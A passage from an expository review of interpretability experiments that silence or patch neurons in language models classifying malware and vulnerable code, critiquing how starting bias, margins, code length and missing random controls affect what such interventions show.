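| None | 41% | 71% |
| Toward "benign" | 11% | 34% |
| Toward "malicious" | 78% | 94% |

After a shift toward "benign", Qwen gives that answer for almost nine in ten packages, while Llama's answers are still mixed. A shift toward "malicious" makes Llama answer "malicious" almost every time and has a weaker effect on Qwen. Someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the neurons work differently in the two models, even though the calculation shifts both by the same amount. Accuracy would hardly help correct this impression, since it stays between 43% and 48% in all six cases.

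Dong and colleagues' tool-calling experiments support this explanation outside code, but it is still a conjecture for malicious packages. The differences in starting bias are real, but the abstract doesn't connect them to the effects of changing neurons.

A model's bias also depends on the packages it is given. Gao and colleagues split their test set by the number of import statements, which load other code. Llama 3 8B flagged 77% of malicious packages with fewer than ten imports but only 16% of those with ten or more. It flagged about three-quarters of the benign packages in both groups. An intervention that pushes the model toward answering "malicious" would have much more room to improve recall on packages with many imports. Two studies of the same model could also get different results because they sampled different packages.

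The effect of an intervention also depends on the typical size of the margins. Two hypothetical models could both have 84% accuracy and no bias. In the first, the malicious margins average +1 and the benign margins −1, with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, all these figures are three times as large. The models rank packages equally well and give the same labels. Subtracting 1.5 from every margin lowers the first model's accuracy to 65% and its recall on malicious packages to 31%, but lowers the second model's accuracy only to 81% and its recall to 69%. An intervention would have to subtract 4.5 from the second model's margins to have the same effect.

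Doubling activations in Llama, Mistral and Qwen applies the same factor to each model, but the resulting change in the margin depends on how active the neurons were, how strongly their output affects the label words, and how far the margin was from zero initially. This follows from arithmetic, but testing whether it explains the differences among the three models requires their margins.

### Redundancy and the number of neurons

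Models may also differ in how much their later layers compensate for silenced neurons. *The Hydra Effect* measured this compensation on tasks other than code. If later layers restored 70% of a loss in one model and 20% of the same initial loss in another, silencing would move the second model's margins more than twice as far. How much these three models compensate for silenced malware neurons is unknown.

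A behaviour that depends on only a few neurons should be easier to change than one spread across many. *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes this point about refusals of harmful requests. It attributes refusals to a tiny fraction of the network and proposes a ratio to predict how vulnerable a model's refusals are. The ratio might not predict anything about malware verdicts, since refusing a request and classifying a file are different tasks, but it takes only seconds to compute for each model, so this would be easy to check.

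Any of these explanations could fit the conclusion that each model represents malware detection differently. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks, so neuron 500 in layer 12 of Llama has no special relation to the neuron with the same position in Mistral. The top-ranked neurons can also be in different layers even if the models detect malware in the same way. For example, one model might identify a suspicious call in layer 10 and another in layer 18. To show that the methods differ, researchers would have to find out what the neurons respond to, for instance whether one model relies on network calls and another on encoded text.

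Changing a fixed number of neurons probably explains little of the difference among these three models. A hundred neurons are a larger share of a small network than of a big one, and NeuronLLM's recipe did have a smaller effect on a 13-billion-parameter model than on two 7-billion-parameter ones. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have exactly the same number of feed-forward neurons, so if the same number was changed in both, the share changed cannot explain differences between them. Qwen2.5-7B has about 16% more, so matching Llama's share would take 116 neurons instead of 100. That gap is too small to explain much unless the effect is extremely sensitive to the exact number.

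### Prompts and label words

Ryan and colleagues found that rewording the same question, without altering any neurons, could improve one model's classifications and worsen another's. When asked directly, Phi-4 had an F1 score of 0.14 to 0.15 and Granite-4.0-H-Small scored 0.92. When the models were told to explore several lines of reasoning before answering, Phi-4 rose to between 0.75 and 0.82, while Granite fell to between 0.20 and 0.25. Flagging every file in the test set would score about 0.18, so the low scores suggest that the models flagged nearly all the files.

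Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered almost every model's score. Eleven of the 13 models scored between 0.14 and 0.22, while Gemma-4-31B scored about 0.5 and GPT-4.1 still labelled everything correctly. The scores are imprecise because there were only ten malicious files, but Llama-3.3's drop from 0.92 to 0.15 is far too large for the small sample to explain. A neuron experiment that uses the same prompt for every model may therefore start with some models already close to failing at the task.

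The label words could add to the difference. The three models that Dao and colleagues studied have different vocabularies, with about 128,000 tokens for Llama, 33,000 for Mistral and 152,000 for Qwen, so a word such as "malicious" may be one token in one model and several in another. If the researcher scores only the first token, which could be a fragment such as "mal", the margin measures something slightly different in each model. Experiments on tasks other than code, including those of Guo and Yuan, show that changing label words can cause or prevent a collapse. They didn't involve these three models or neuron interventions, so the effect of wording on the malware result is also a conjecture.

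Vocabulary size also affects the intervention. Mistral's smaller vocabulary usually splits a file into more tokens than Llama's does, so a hook that changes neurons at every token changes them at more positions in Mistral. More of a long file may also fall outside the researcher's token limit.

### A fair comparison across models

A fair comparison would give all three models the same packages, truncated to the same text rather than the same number of tokens. The truncated text of each malicious package must include the malicious file. After removing near-duplicates, the researcher would divide the packages into three groups: one to select the neurons, one to choose how many to change and the scaling factor, and one to measure the result. Related packages should stay in the same group. Benign packages should match the malicious ones in length and in whether they have an installation script,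 or the selected neurons may respond to those features.

Before changing anything, the researcher would record every margin and report AUROC and the recall on each class, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the labels. Reading the margin directly also avoids the randomness of sampled answers. Ryan and colleagues found that, with one prompt, Qwen-3 Coder's F1 score was 0 at the lowest randomness setting and 1 at the highest, so a single sampled run can misrepresent a model.

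The researcher would then apply the same selection rule in each model and vary the strength of the intervention. Comparing the models at a factor of two is a reasonable way to see what doubling does. A better way to compare the neurons' roles is to match the average shift in the margin, measured in standard deviations of each model's original margins. If a one-deviation shift leaves AUROC unchanged in Llama but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.70 in Mistral, the neurons contribute differently in the two models. If AUROC stays level in both, the earlier difference in accuracy probably came from starting bias or the size of the margins.

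Each model needs its own random controls, because some networks are easier to disturb than others. A margin shift of 2.0 from the selected neurons would be impressive in a model where random sets of neurons shift it by 0.1, but not in one where they shift it by 1.8. The random sets should match the selected neurons in number and layer, and preferably in typical activation, since silencing a very active neuron makes a larger change than silencing a less active one.

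Differences between models also need to be tested directly. Suppose the intervention changes 10% of each model's answers on 1,000 packages, and accuracy rises by four points in Llama and one point in Mistral. Each gain has a standard error of about one point, so the three-point gap is only about twice its own standard error. A statistically significant gain in Llama and a nonsignificant one in Mistral would not be enough to conclude that the intervention works in Llama but not in Mistral.

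Even a careful comparison of three models can't identify the cause of a difference, because the models differ in training data, vocabulary, architecture and many other ways. Researchers can test an explanation better by changing the suspected cause within one model. To test starting bias, they can add a constant to each model's logit for "malicious" so that all three flag half the packages, then repeat the neuron intervention. If the models now respond alike, starting bias explains the difference. To test wording, they can change the label words while keeping the neurons fixed.

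Checking for redundancy takes more work. The researcher can calculate how much the silenced neurons contribute directly to the margin between the two label scores, then compare that with how much the margin changes when the model runs with those neurons silenced. A change much smaller than the direct contribution would suggest that later layers compensate for the silenced neurons.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was made by further training the base model Llama-3.1-8B, so each neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other. Applying the same intervention to both would show whether that training changed the neurons' role in the verdict, which comparing Llama with Qwen cannot show.

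## Vulnerability detection in Gemma-2-2b

In May 2026, Al Atiiq and colleagues reported an experiment on a related task, vulnerability detection. They set 20 neurons to zero in one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Recall on vulnerable functions fell from 100% to 50.6%, while recall on safe functions fell only to 94.1%. The researchers conclude that these neurons carry the model's signal that code is vulnerable.

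The figures show that the intervention pushed answers toward "safe", but not that Gemma-2-2b was good at finding vulnerabilities, because the researchers ran the test only on functions the model had already classified correctly.

### The functions from PrimeVul

The study used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues built that dataset by merging four older collections of security fixes, removing duplicates and relabelling the rest. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. Under one of the labelling rules, a function counts as vulnerable if the US National Vulnerability Database mentions it by name. PrimeVul's label error rate is 8–14%, so perhaps 19 to 33 of the 236 functions labelled vulnerable in the Gemma study are mislabelled.

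PrimeVul is much harder than the datasets it replaced. Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on one of the older datasets, where it reached an F1 score of 68%. The same trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised that to only 18%.

Larger models also struggle with its pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 200 of these pairs to seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded. The models flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one in only 7–18% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. On a mixed set of pairs, the verdicts of Gemma-2-9b, a larger relative of the neuron study's model, ranked the vulnerable version higher about half the time, no better than chance.

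Al Atiiq and colleagues used Gemma-2-2b without further training. They do not report the prompt or the label words, so other researchers can't tell which scores decided the answer. They also do not say whether the safe functions were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones or unrelated code.

### Counting the changed answers

The researchers zeroed the 20 neurons in layer 7 whose average activation on vulnerable code most exceeded their average on safe code. They also replaced the activations of layers 6, 7, 10 and 11, one layer at a time, with their averages over the dataset, and silenced one attention head, head 2 in layer 0. (Attention blocks contain several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel.)

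The paper reports percentages but not the number of functions tested. The counts can be reconstructed because overall accuracy is an average of the two recalls, weighted by the shares of vulnerable and safe functions. With the 20 neurons silenced, recall was 50.6% on vulnerable functions and 94.1% on safe ones, and overall accuracy was 82.3%, so about 27% of the functions must be vulnerable. A test of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions reproduces every published rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

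| Component removed | Recall on vulnerable | Recall on safe | Vulnerable functions newly called "safe" | Safe functions newly called "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% | 41 | 13 |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% | 60 | 12 |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% | 67 | 82 |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% | 67 | 7 |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% | 78 | 78 |
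| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% | 32 | 11 |

If the 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions were all the ones that the unmodified model classified correctly, it detected 35% of the 236 vulnerable functions and correctly classified 94% of the safe ones. It would have been right on 65% of the whole sample and already strongly tended to answer "safe". These figures are a reconstruction, because the researchers describe their test set only as a subset of the correctly classified samples. If they left out some correct cases, the model did better than this.

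The model already leaned toward "safe", and silencing the 20 neurons strengthened that lean, as did removing layer 6 or layer 10. Each result is a partial class collapse, and a downward shift in the label margin would explain most of it.

Removing layer 11 had a different effect. By the reconstructed counts, the model then flagged 35% of the safe functions as vulnerable but only 6% of the vulnerable ones. It still called 83 functions vulnerable, because as many answers changed from "safe" to "vulnerable" as the other way. Al Atiiq and colleagues write that the removal blinded the model to vulnerabilities, and the recall of 6.0% seems to support that, but a shift toward "safe" can't produce this reversal. Perhaps the rest of the network tended toward the wrong answer on these functions and layer 11 corrected it, or perhaps a constant value in that layer disrupts the later ones. Only four of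 the 26 layers were tested, and removing layer 11 did the most damage among those four.

Because the test includes only functions that the model classified correctly, every change of label counts as damage. By the reconstruction, the other 167 functions in the sample include 14 false alarms, and silencing neurons that favour "vulnerable" might have fixed some of them. AUROC on the tested functions wouldn't help distinguish a loss of discrimination from a shift in bias, since it starts at 100% when every vulnerable function has a positive margin and every safe one a negative margin. Making that distinction would require the margins of all 472 functions.

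### An asymmetry between the two directions of patching

In a separate experiment, the researchers averaged a layer's activations over safe functions and injected the average into runs on vulnerable ones, then did the reverse. They also varied a coefficient that controls the injection's strength.

Injecting the "safe" average into layers 0 to 9 changed fewer than 20% of the answers. The effect peaked at layer 14, where the model switched its answer to "safe" for more than 45% of the vulnerable functions at the standard strength. Switching its answer to "vulnerable" for safe functions took a much higher coefficient. Al Atiiq and colleagues infer that the model has a robust prior for safety, while its features for vulnerability are more specific and sparse.

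The model's starting bias could produce the same asymmetry without any difference in how it represents the two classes. Suppose the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. Recalls of 35% and 94% then imply average margins of −0.38 for vulnerable functions and −1.56 for safe ones. Most of the vulnerable functions that the model classifies correctly have margins just above zero, so lowering every margin by 0.55 would flip half of them. Flipping half of the correctly classified safe functions would require raising the margins by 1.63, about three times as much.

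This calculation relies on the reconstructed counts. One could check it by repeating the patching after offsetting the bias with a constant, as suggested for the malware models.

### No random neurons for comparison

The same imbalance affects the result for the 20 neurons. If correct "vulnerable" answers are close to the threshold, almost any disturbance will flip more of them than of the "safe" answers. The ablation table doesn't include a random set of 20 neurons from layer 7, so it doesn't show how much of the drop to 50.6% comes from this closeness to the threshold.

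Zeroing the 20 neurons flipped 6% of the correct "safe" answers and 49% of the correct "vulnerable" ones. The normal distributions from the patching example give a rough estimate of how much of this gap is due to fragility. Under those distributions, random noise that favours neither label would flip about 22% of the correct "vulnerable" answers if it were strong enough to flip 6% of the correct "safe" ones. By this estimate, fragility explains a good part of the effect but not all of it, and the neurons probably push toward "vulnerable". However, zeroing any 20 active neurons might push answers in one direction, and only tests on random sets of neurons can rule that out.

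Silencing a single attention head in the first layer flipped 32 of the 83 vulnerable functions, compared with 41 for the neurons, which is another reason for caution. The sample is also small, so with 42 of 83 functions still correct, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 40% to 61%.

The study describes no separate test set either. The researchers apparently ranked the neurons on the same functions they later used for the ablation. With 236 functions in each class and 16,000 units to choose from, the top 20 would differ between the classes by at least 0.28 standard deviations even if none had any real connection to vulnerability. The researchers present a heatmap as visual confirmation that the chosen neurons are more active on vulnerable code, but it would be convincing only if it used functions that played no part in choosing the neurons.

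Reusing the functions probably did less harm to the ablation result. The ranking didn't use the model's answers, so it could not directly favour neurons whose removal happened to flip those answers. Still, nobody has shown that removing these 20 neurons would have a similar effect on new functions.

### Neurons or transcoder features

It is also unclear what the 20 "neurons" are. Al Atiiq and colleagues ran the model through Circuit Tracer, a software library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe in detail. It combines a language model with a set of transcoders, one for each feed-forward layer. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer while using far fewer active units. From the layer's input h it computes

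z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the vector that the feature adds to the output. A feature resembles a neuron, but it is part of the transcoder that imitates Gemma's layer, not part of Gemma itself. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released the transcoders for this model, reports that replacing the real layers with them makes the model's predictions worse.

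It is unclear whether the researchers silenced the model's real hidden units or transcoder features. They used the Circuit Tracer library, which can record and change transcoder features but, as Hanna and colleagues explain, also allows ordinary interventions on the original model. The researchers describe "MLP neurons" and "post-activation" values, which suggests hidden units. But they also say that 20 neurons are less than 0.2% of the layer, which fits transcoder features better. Twenty units would be 0.22% of the 9,216 hidden units in each Gemma-2-2b feed-forward layer, while 20 features would be 0.12% of the roughly 16,000 in the layer-7 transcoder listed in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

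At least one other part of the study must have used transcoder features. The researchers counted a unit as active if its absolute value exceeded 0.000001, and found an average of 5,000 to 15,000 active units per layer for safe functions. Real gated neurons are almost never that close to zero, so nearly all 9,216 in a layer would count as active at every token, and a text of two tokens would already exceed 15,000. The counts make sense only if the units are usually off, as transcoder features are.

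The meaning of the ablation result depends on whether the researchers silenced neurons or transcoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how often a transcoder feature closely matches a single neuron in both the direction it detects and the direction it writes. In Gemma 3 4B, a newer model, such features accounted for almost none of the activity in early layers and more than half of it from the middle of the network onward. Layer 7 is about a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-2b. If the researchers silenced transcoder features there, most of them probably didn't match a single neuron, and the result would concern 20 learned directions, each involving many neurons. The study's code should show which activations the intervention changed.

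### The "safety detector" interpretation

The study's best-known claim is that some attention heads act as "safety detectors". Al Atiiq and colleagues scored each head on how sharply it focused on particular tokens, and the top five heads all focused more sharply on safe code than on vulnerable code. The researchers suggest that these heads recognise protective patterns such as boundary checks, which confirm that an operation stays inside its block of memory. On this account, the model calls code vulnerable when it finds no such pattern.

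If the model answers "vulnerable" by default, removing a safety detector should produce more "vulnerable" answers. The ablation table covers only one of the five safety detectors, head 2 in layer 0, and silencing it produced more "safe" answers instead. By the reconstructed counts, the answer changed to "safe" for 32 vulnerable functions and to "vulnerable" for 11 safe ones.

The simplest alternative is that the model answers "safe" by default and needs positive evidence to answer "vulnerable". Removing components would then tend to destroy that evidence and push answers toward "safe", as most of the ablations did. The researchers lean toward this view in places. When discussing layer 11, they say its default state is neutral or safe, though elsewhere they write that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it finds no familiar safety pattern.

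The neuron result fits both accounts. Suppose the heads detect safety patterns and suppress the 20 neurons in layer 7 when one is present. Without a pattern, the neurons would be active and push the answer toward "vulnerable". Silencing them would then move answers toward "safe", even though the model had detected the vulnerability by the absence of a safeguard.

Silencing the heads would separate the accounts better. Testing the top-ranked head, in layer 5, is more important than testing the one in layer 0, whose role the researchers describe only as an initial focus on token embeddings. If the absence account is right, silencing the layer-5 head should raise the margin for "vulnerable", mainly on safe functions that contain boundary checks, and strengthening it should lower the margin. Silencing random heads from the same layer should have little effect. The researchers could run a similar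 test on neurons by silencing the 20 most active on safe code, since they silenced only neurons more active on vulnerable code.

### Function length as an alternative explanation

The heads and neurons may respond to the length of the code rather than to its security, as both accounts assume. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided PrimeVul's training functions by length into five groups of about equal size. In the group with the shortest functions, 0.27% were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the group with the longest. Ranking the test functions by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.813, almost as good as the 0.836 that CodeBERT reached after training on the dataset. Among functions of nearly equal length, CodeBERT's AUROC was 0.670.

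Al Atiiq and colleagues do not report matching the functions for length, and judging by their counts of active features, the vulnerable functions seem to have been much longer. Vulnerable functions averaged 25,000 to 220,000 active features, and safe ones 5,000 to 15,000. A layer's transcoder has only about 16,000 features, so the larger figures must be totals over many tokens. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to input length. At about 100 active features per token, which is typical of these transcoders, the counts correspond to about 50 to 150 tokens for safe functions and 250 to 2,200 for vulnerable ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues interpret the difference as more intensive computation on vulnerable code, but longer inputs would explain it.

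Length could also create the "safety detectors". The score for each head is

I = (P_vulnerable − P_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

P is the head's average peak attention, the largest share it gives to any one token. H is its average entropy, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over more tokens. A negative score marks a safety detector. A head that ignored the code and divided its attention equally among all tokens would have a peak of 0.01 and an entropy of 4.61 on a safe function of 100 tokens, and a peak of 0.004 and an entropy of 5.52 on a vulnerable function of 250 tokens. Its score would be −0.46. The five heads in the study scored between −0.41 and −0.49, so a difference in length alone could produce scores of that size.

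Real heads do not spread their attention evenly, and the highest-ranked head's attention peaked sharply on particular tokens of safe functions, so it may well respond to something in the code. But until researchers repeat the scoring on functions of equal length, the scores are weak evidence that any head detects safeguards.

Other simple properties of the code could have the same effect. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 measures such as the number of loops and local variables. Its F1 score on PrimeVul was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best language model they trained. When they edited the code to change one of these measures, the language models' predictions tended to shift.

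An experiment by Bian and colleagues could be adapted to test the safety detectors. They took 133 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions in which the repair had made the function longer. CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 12% of pairs. They then added unrelated comments to the vulnerable version until it was longer than the repaired one by as much as it had been shorter. CodeBERT now scored the vulnerable version higher in 91% of pairs, although the comments had not changed what the code did. This finding concerns small models trained on PrimeVul, where longer functions are more often vulnerable. Gemma-2-2b was not trained on PrimeVul in the study and may respond to length differently.

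Researchers could test whether Gemma relies on safety patterns by inserting either irrelevant boundary checks or comments with the same number of tokens into each vulnerable function. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that attackers could add useless checks to make vulnerable code look safe. If the model relies on safety patterns, the checks should lower the margin for "vulnerable" more than the comments do, and silencing the proposed safety heads should remove most of that difference. If checks and comments change the margin equally, the model is probably responding to length.

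## What a changed prediction proves about the selected neurons

Al Atiiq and colleagues silenced 20 units in Gemma-2-2b, which changed about half of the model's correct "vulnerable" answers to "safe". They concluded that the units carry the model's vulnerability signal, but the changed answers show only that setting the units to zero can change its verdict. Overstatement of this kind is common. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the inner workings of models and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported.

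A flipped label can seem to support five claims about a set of neurons, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: the neurons affect the answer | Make the same change to these neurons and to random ones | The selected neurons move the margin more |
| Necessity: the model cannot give the answer without them | Remove their contribution and leave everything else | The answer disappears |
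| Sufficiency: they can produce the answer | Copy their values into a run on a file with the other label | The answer appears |
| Uniqueness: no other neurons could do it | Look for other sets with the same effect | The search finds none |
| Content: they carry information about the code | Replace their values with values from other files of the same class, then of the other class | Only the other class's values move the margin |

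*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The usual test is weaker, because the rest of the network keeps running while the researcher copies in the component's values. If twelve neurons pass this weaker test, they are sufficient only together with hundreds of thousands of others. The copied values might also produce the answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

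It is easy to disprove that the selected neurons are the only ones that can change a prediction, because one other set with the same effect is enough. Proving it is almost impossible because researchers would have to test every other set, and Llama-3.1-8B has more than 100 billion possible pairs of feed-forward neurons alone.

### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

Yavuz tested several of these claims on the same groups of neurons. He was responding to an essay by the AI company Goodfire about Qwen3-32B and a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to produce such an effect and whether removing other neurons could also produce it. A group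 of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

The first of his two studies used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question he silenced each neuron in two layers, one at a time. He kept the six with the largest effects and added six that a gradient estimate ranked highly.

Silencing all 12 neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while silencing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The margin also fell on reworded questions, and it fell by 24% on ten new questions. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

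Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The swap had little effect because, as mentioned earlier, these neurons' activations hardly vary. The neurons influence the answer, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they carry information about Paris. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, which would be strange if it stored a fact about one country.

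The neurons may still carry some information. All the questions had the same format, so a neuron that responds to "choose one of two letters" would also have been constant. Comparing the neurons' activations on these questions with those on a different kind of question would test this.

### How a constant neuron can look like a detector

A neuron with the same activation on every input always adds the same vector to the running representation, so it works like a bias term, a fixed amount that a layer adds regardless of its input. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows this equivalence algebraically.

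Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on malicious files and 2.9 on benign ones, and each unit of activation raises the margin for "malicious" by 0.4. Silencing the neuron on a malicious file lowers the margin by 1.2. If the margin was +0.8, it falls to −0.4 and the label changes to "benign", just as it might if the neuron detected malware. Setting the neuron to its benign value instead lowers the margin by only 0.04, and the label stays the same.

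A neuron that has the same value on every file can even help a model tell the classes apart. For example, a later neuron might add its input to the margin when the input is positive and add nothing otherwise. If its input is the sum of a constant 1 from the earlier neuron and a signal that is +1 on malicious files and −1 on benign ones, it adds 2 to the margin of malicious files and 0 to that of benign ones. Silencing the earlier neuron reduces the 2 to 1, which halves the gap between the classes and could lower AUROC.

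Yavuz's layer-14 neuron probably works in this indirect way. It still had the largest effect after he swapped the two options, so it can't simply be adding to the score of one letter.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case of nearly constant values. In LLaMA2-7B, up to four numbers in the running representation, which are not feed-forward neurons, are thousands of times larger than a typical one and vary little between inputs. Setting them to zero in one layer cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%, so accuracy depended on their average values but not on their small variations.

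But low variation alone doesn't prove that a neuron acts as a constant. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 90 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some of them in the attention blocks, that are strongly active on every kind of task and vary little relative to their size. Silencing all 90 reduced the model's scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual problems and coding, while silencing 90 random units barely changed them. Holding the 90 units at their average values also reduced every score to zero, so the model depended on how their values changed from token to token. Finding out whether a neuron's variation matters therefore requires replacing its value and running the model.

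Dao and colleagues used the same Llama model to classify malware. If a selection of malware neurons happened to include units like these, silencing it could cause a general breakdown that looks like class collapse.

### A few of the twelve are often enough

Yavuz's second study used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" The model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. He gave 20 such questions to each of three small models and kept those that the model answered correctly by a reasonable margin. For each remaining question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone, to see whether the model would now give the first step's answer, which is "France" in this example.

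| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chosen neurons flip the margin | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer starts with the first-step answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Random neurons flip the margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest set that flips it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping sets that each flip it | 3 | 7 | 7 |

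The chosen neurons flipped the margin in 28 of the 32 cases. One neuron was enough in eight of those, and two or fewer were enough in half. In 17 of the 28, two sets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone. Presenting the full 12 as the mechanism behind the change would therefore usually overstate how many neurons it takes, and would often wrongly imply that no other neurons could produce it.

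Alternatives were much more common where the model was less confident. Non-overlapping sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. If four neurons each lower the margin by 1.2, any two of them can overturn a margin of 2, which leaves the other two as an alternative. Overturning a margin of 4 takes all four. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

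A set of malware neurons could therefore look unique on files that the model classifies confidently and replaceable on borderline ones, even if the model processes both kinds of file the same way. Researchers who report that a set is unique should also report the original margins.

The evidence that the neurons carry specific content is stronger here than in the capitals study, but still mixed. When Yavuz used a group of neurons on its own question, the margin fell by a median of 152–189%, depending on the model; a fall of more than 100% flips the margin. The same neurons lowered the margins of other two-step questions by only 9–18%, even with values from those questions' own first steps. This suggests that each group is tied to its question. But copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by 85–92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer,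 which doesn't require any information about France.

These experiments are small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and one random group per question. Yavuz also looked for alternatives only among the 12 chosen neurons, so the counts are probably too low.

### Compensation after ablation

Silencing a neuron can also have too little effect, because other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that completes factual statements. In the examples shown, after the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top answer than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together produced the 70% recovery mentioned earlier. The researchers detected this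 compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution with the effect of running the model without it, as suggested for the malware models.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a different explanation, based on a task that resembles malware classification. Four models judged whether statements were true or false, and two of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are also in the malware study. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict margin, measured by setting those neurons to the values they take on a matching statement with the opposite truth value.

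The researchers also found units, which they call counterweights, that constantly oppose these main neurons. If a main neuron adds 1.0 to the margin and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.4, silencing the main neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the margin falls by only 0.6. The drop is smaller because an opposing effect has stopped, although it looks as if a backup has switched on. Of 81 later units they tested, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 reinforced the main neurons. They had picked units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

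Neurons may be relevant to a label even if silencing them doesn't change it. Antverg and Belinkov found that they could often zero 200 to 400 of the 768 entries in one of multilingual BERT's vectors without affecting its output. Shifting 50 entries toward the other grammatical gender made the model produce the wrong Spanish word 49% of the time, while zeroing the same 50 did so 1% of the time. The shifts were up to eight times the normal difference between the genders, so the entries may have less effect in ordinary use.

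A researcher can find backups by silencing the main set and then looking for other components that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) develops this method for attention heads. If silencing set B lowers the margin by 0.1 in the normal model but by 1.5 once set A is silent, B is probably a backup for A. The model would then need at least one of the two sets, but neither one in particular.

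Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to that region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupted downstream regions that could work without the silenced one. A language model can't recover this way because its weights stay fixed during the test. A large effect may therefore come from later layers receiving an input that never occurred in training.

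### Neurons with several functions

Silencing a neuron removes everything it does, not only the function under study. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests this with words that have two meanings, such as "match". Removing neurons that respond to both meanings damaged the model's predictions for each about equally. In code, silencing a neuron that responds to calls for running another program would similarly affect predictions for both malware and ordinary installers, since both make such calls.

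Neurons for different tasks are often separate, though. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models. Replacing those neurons' activations reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks from the same broad domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Code comprehension was in the same domain as arithmetic and logic. Changing the neurons selected for malware classification might therefore affect a model's mathematics but not its grammar, which would suggest that they contribute to formal reasoning rather than to detecting malice.

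Even if each task has its own neurons, the neurons that matter may differ from file to file. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected important neurons for each example of six tasks. Silencing the neurons shared across a task's examples reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than silencing other tasks' shared neurons. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the typical example's selection. A fixed list of malware neurons could similarly miss most of the neurons that matter for any given package.

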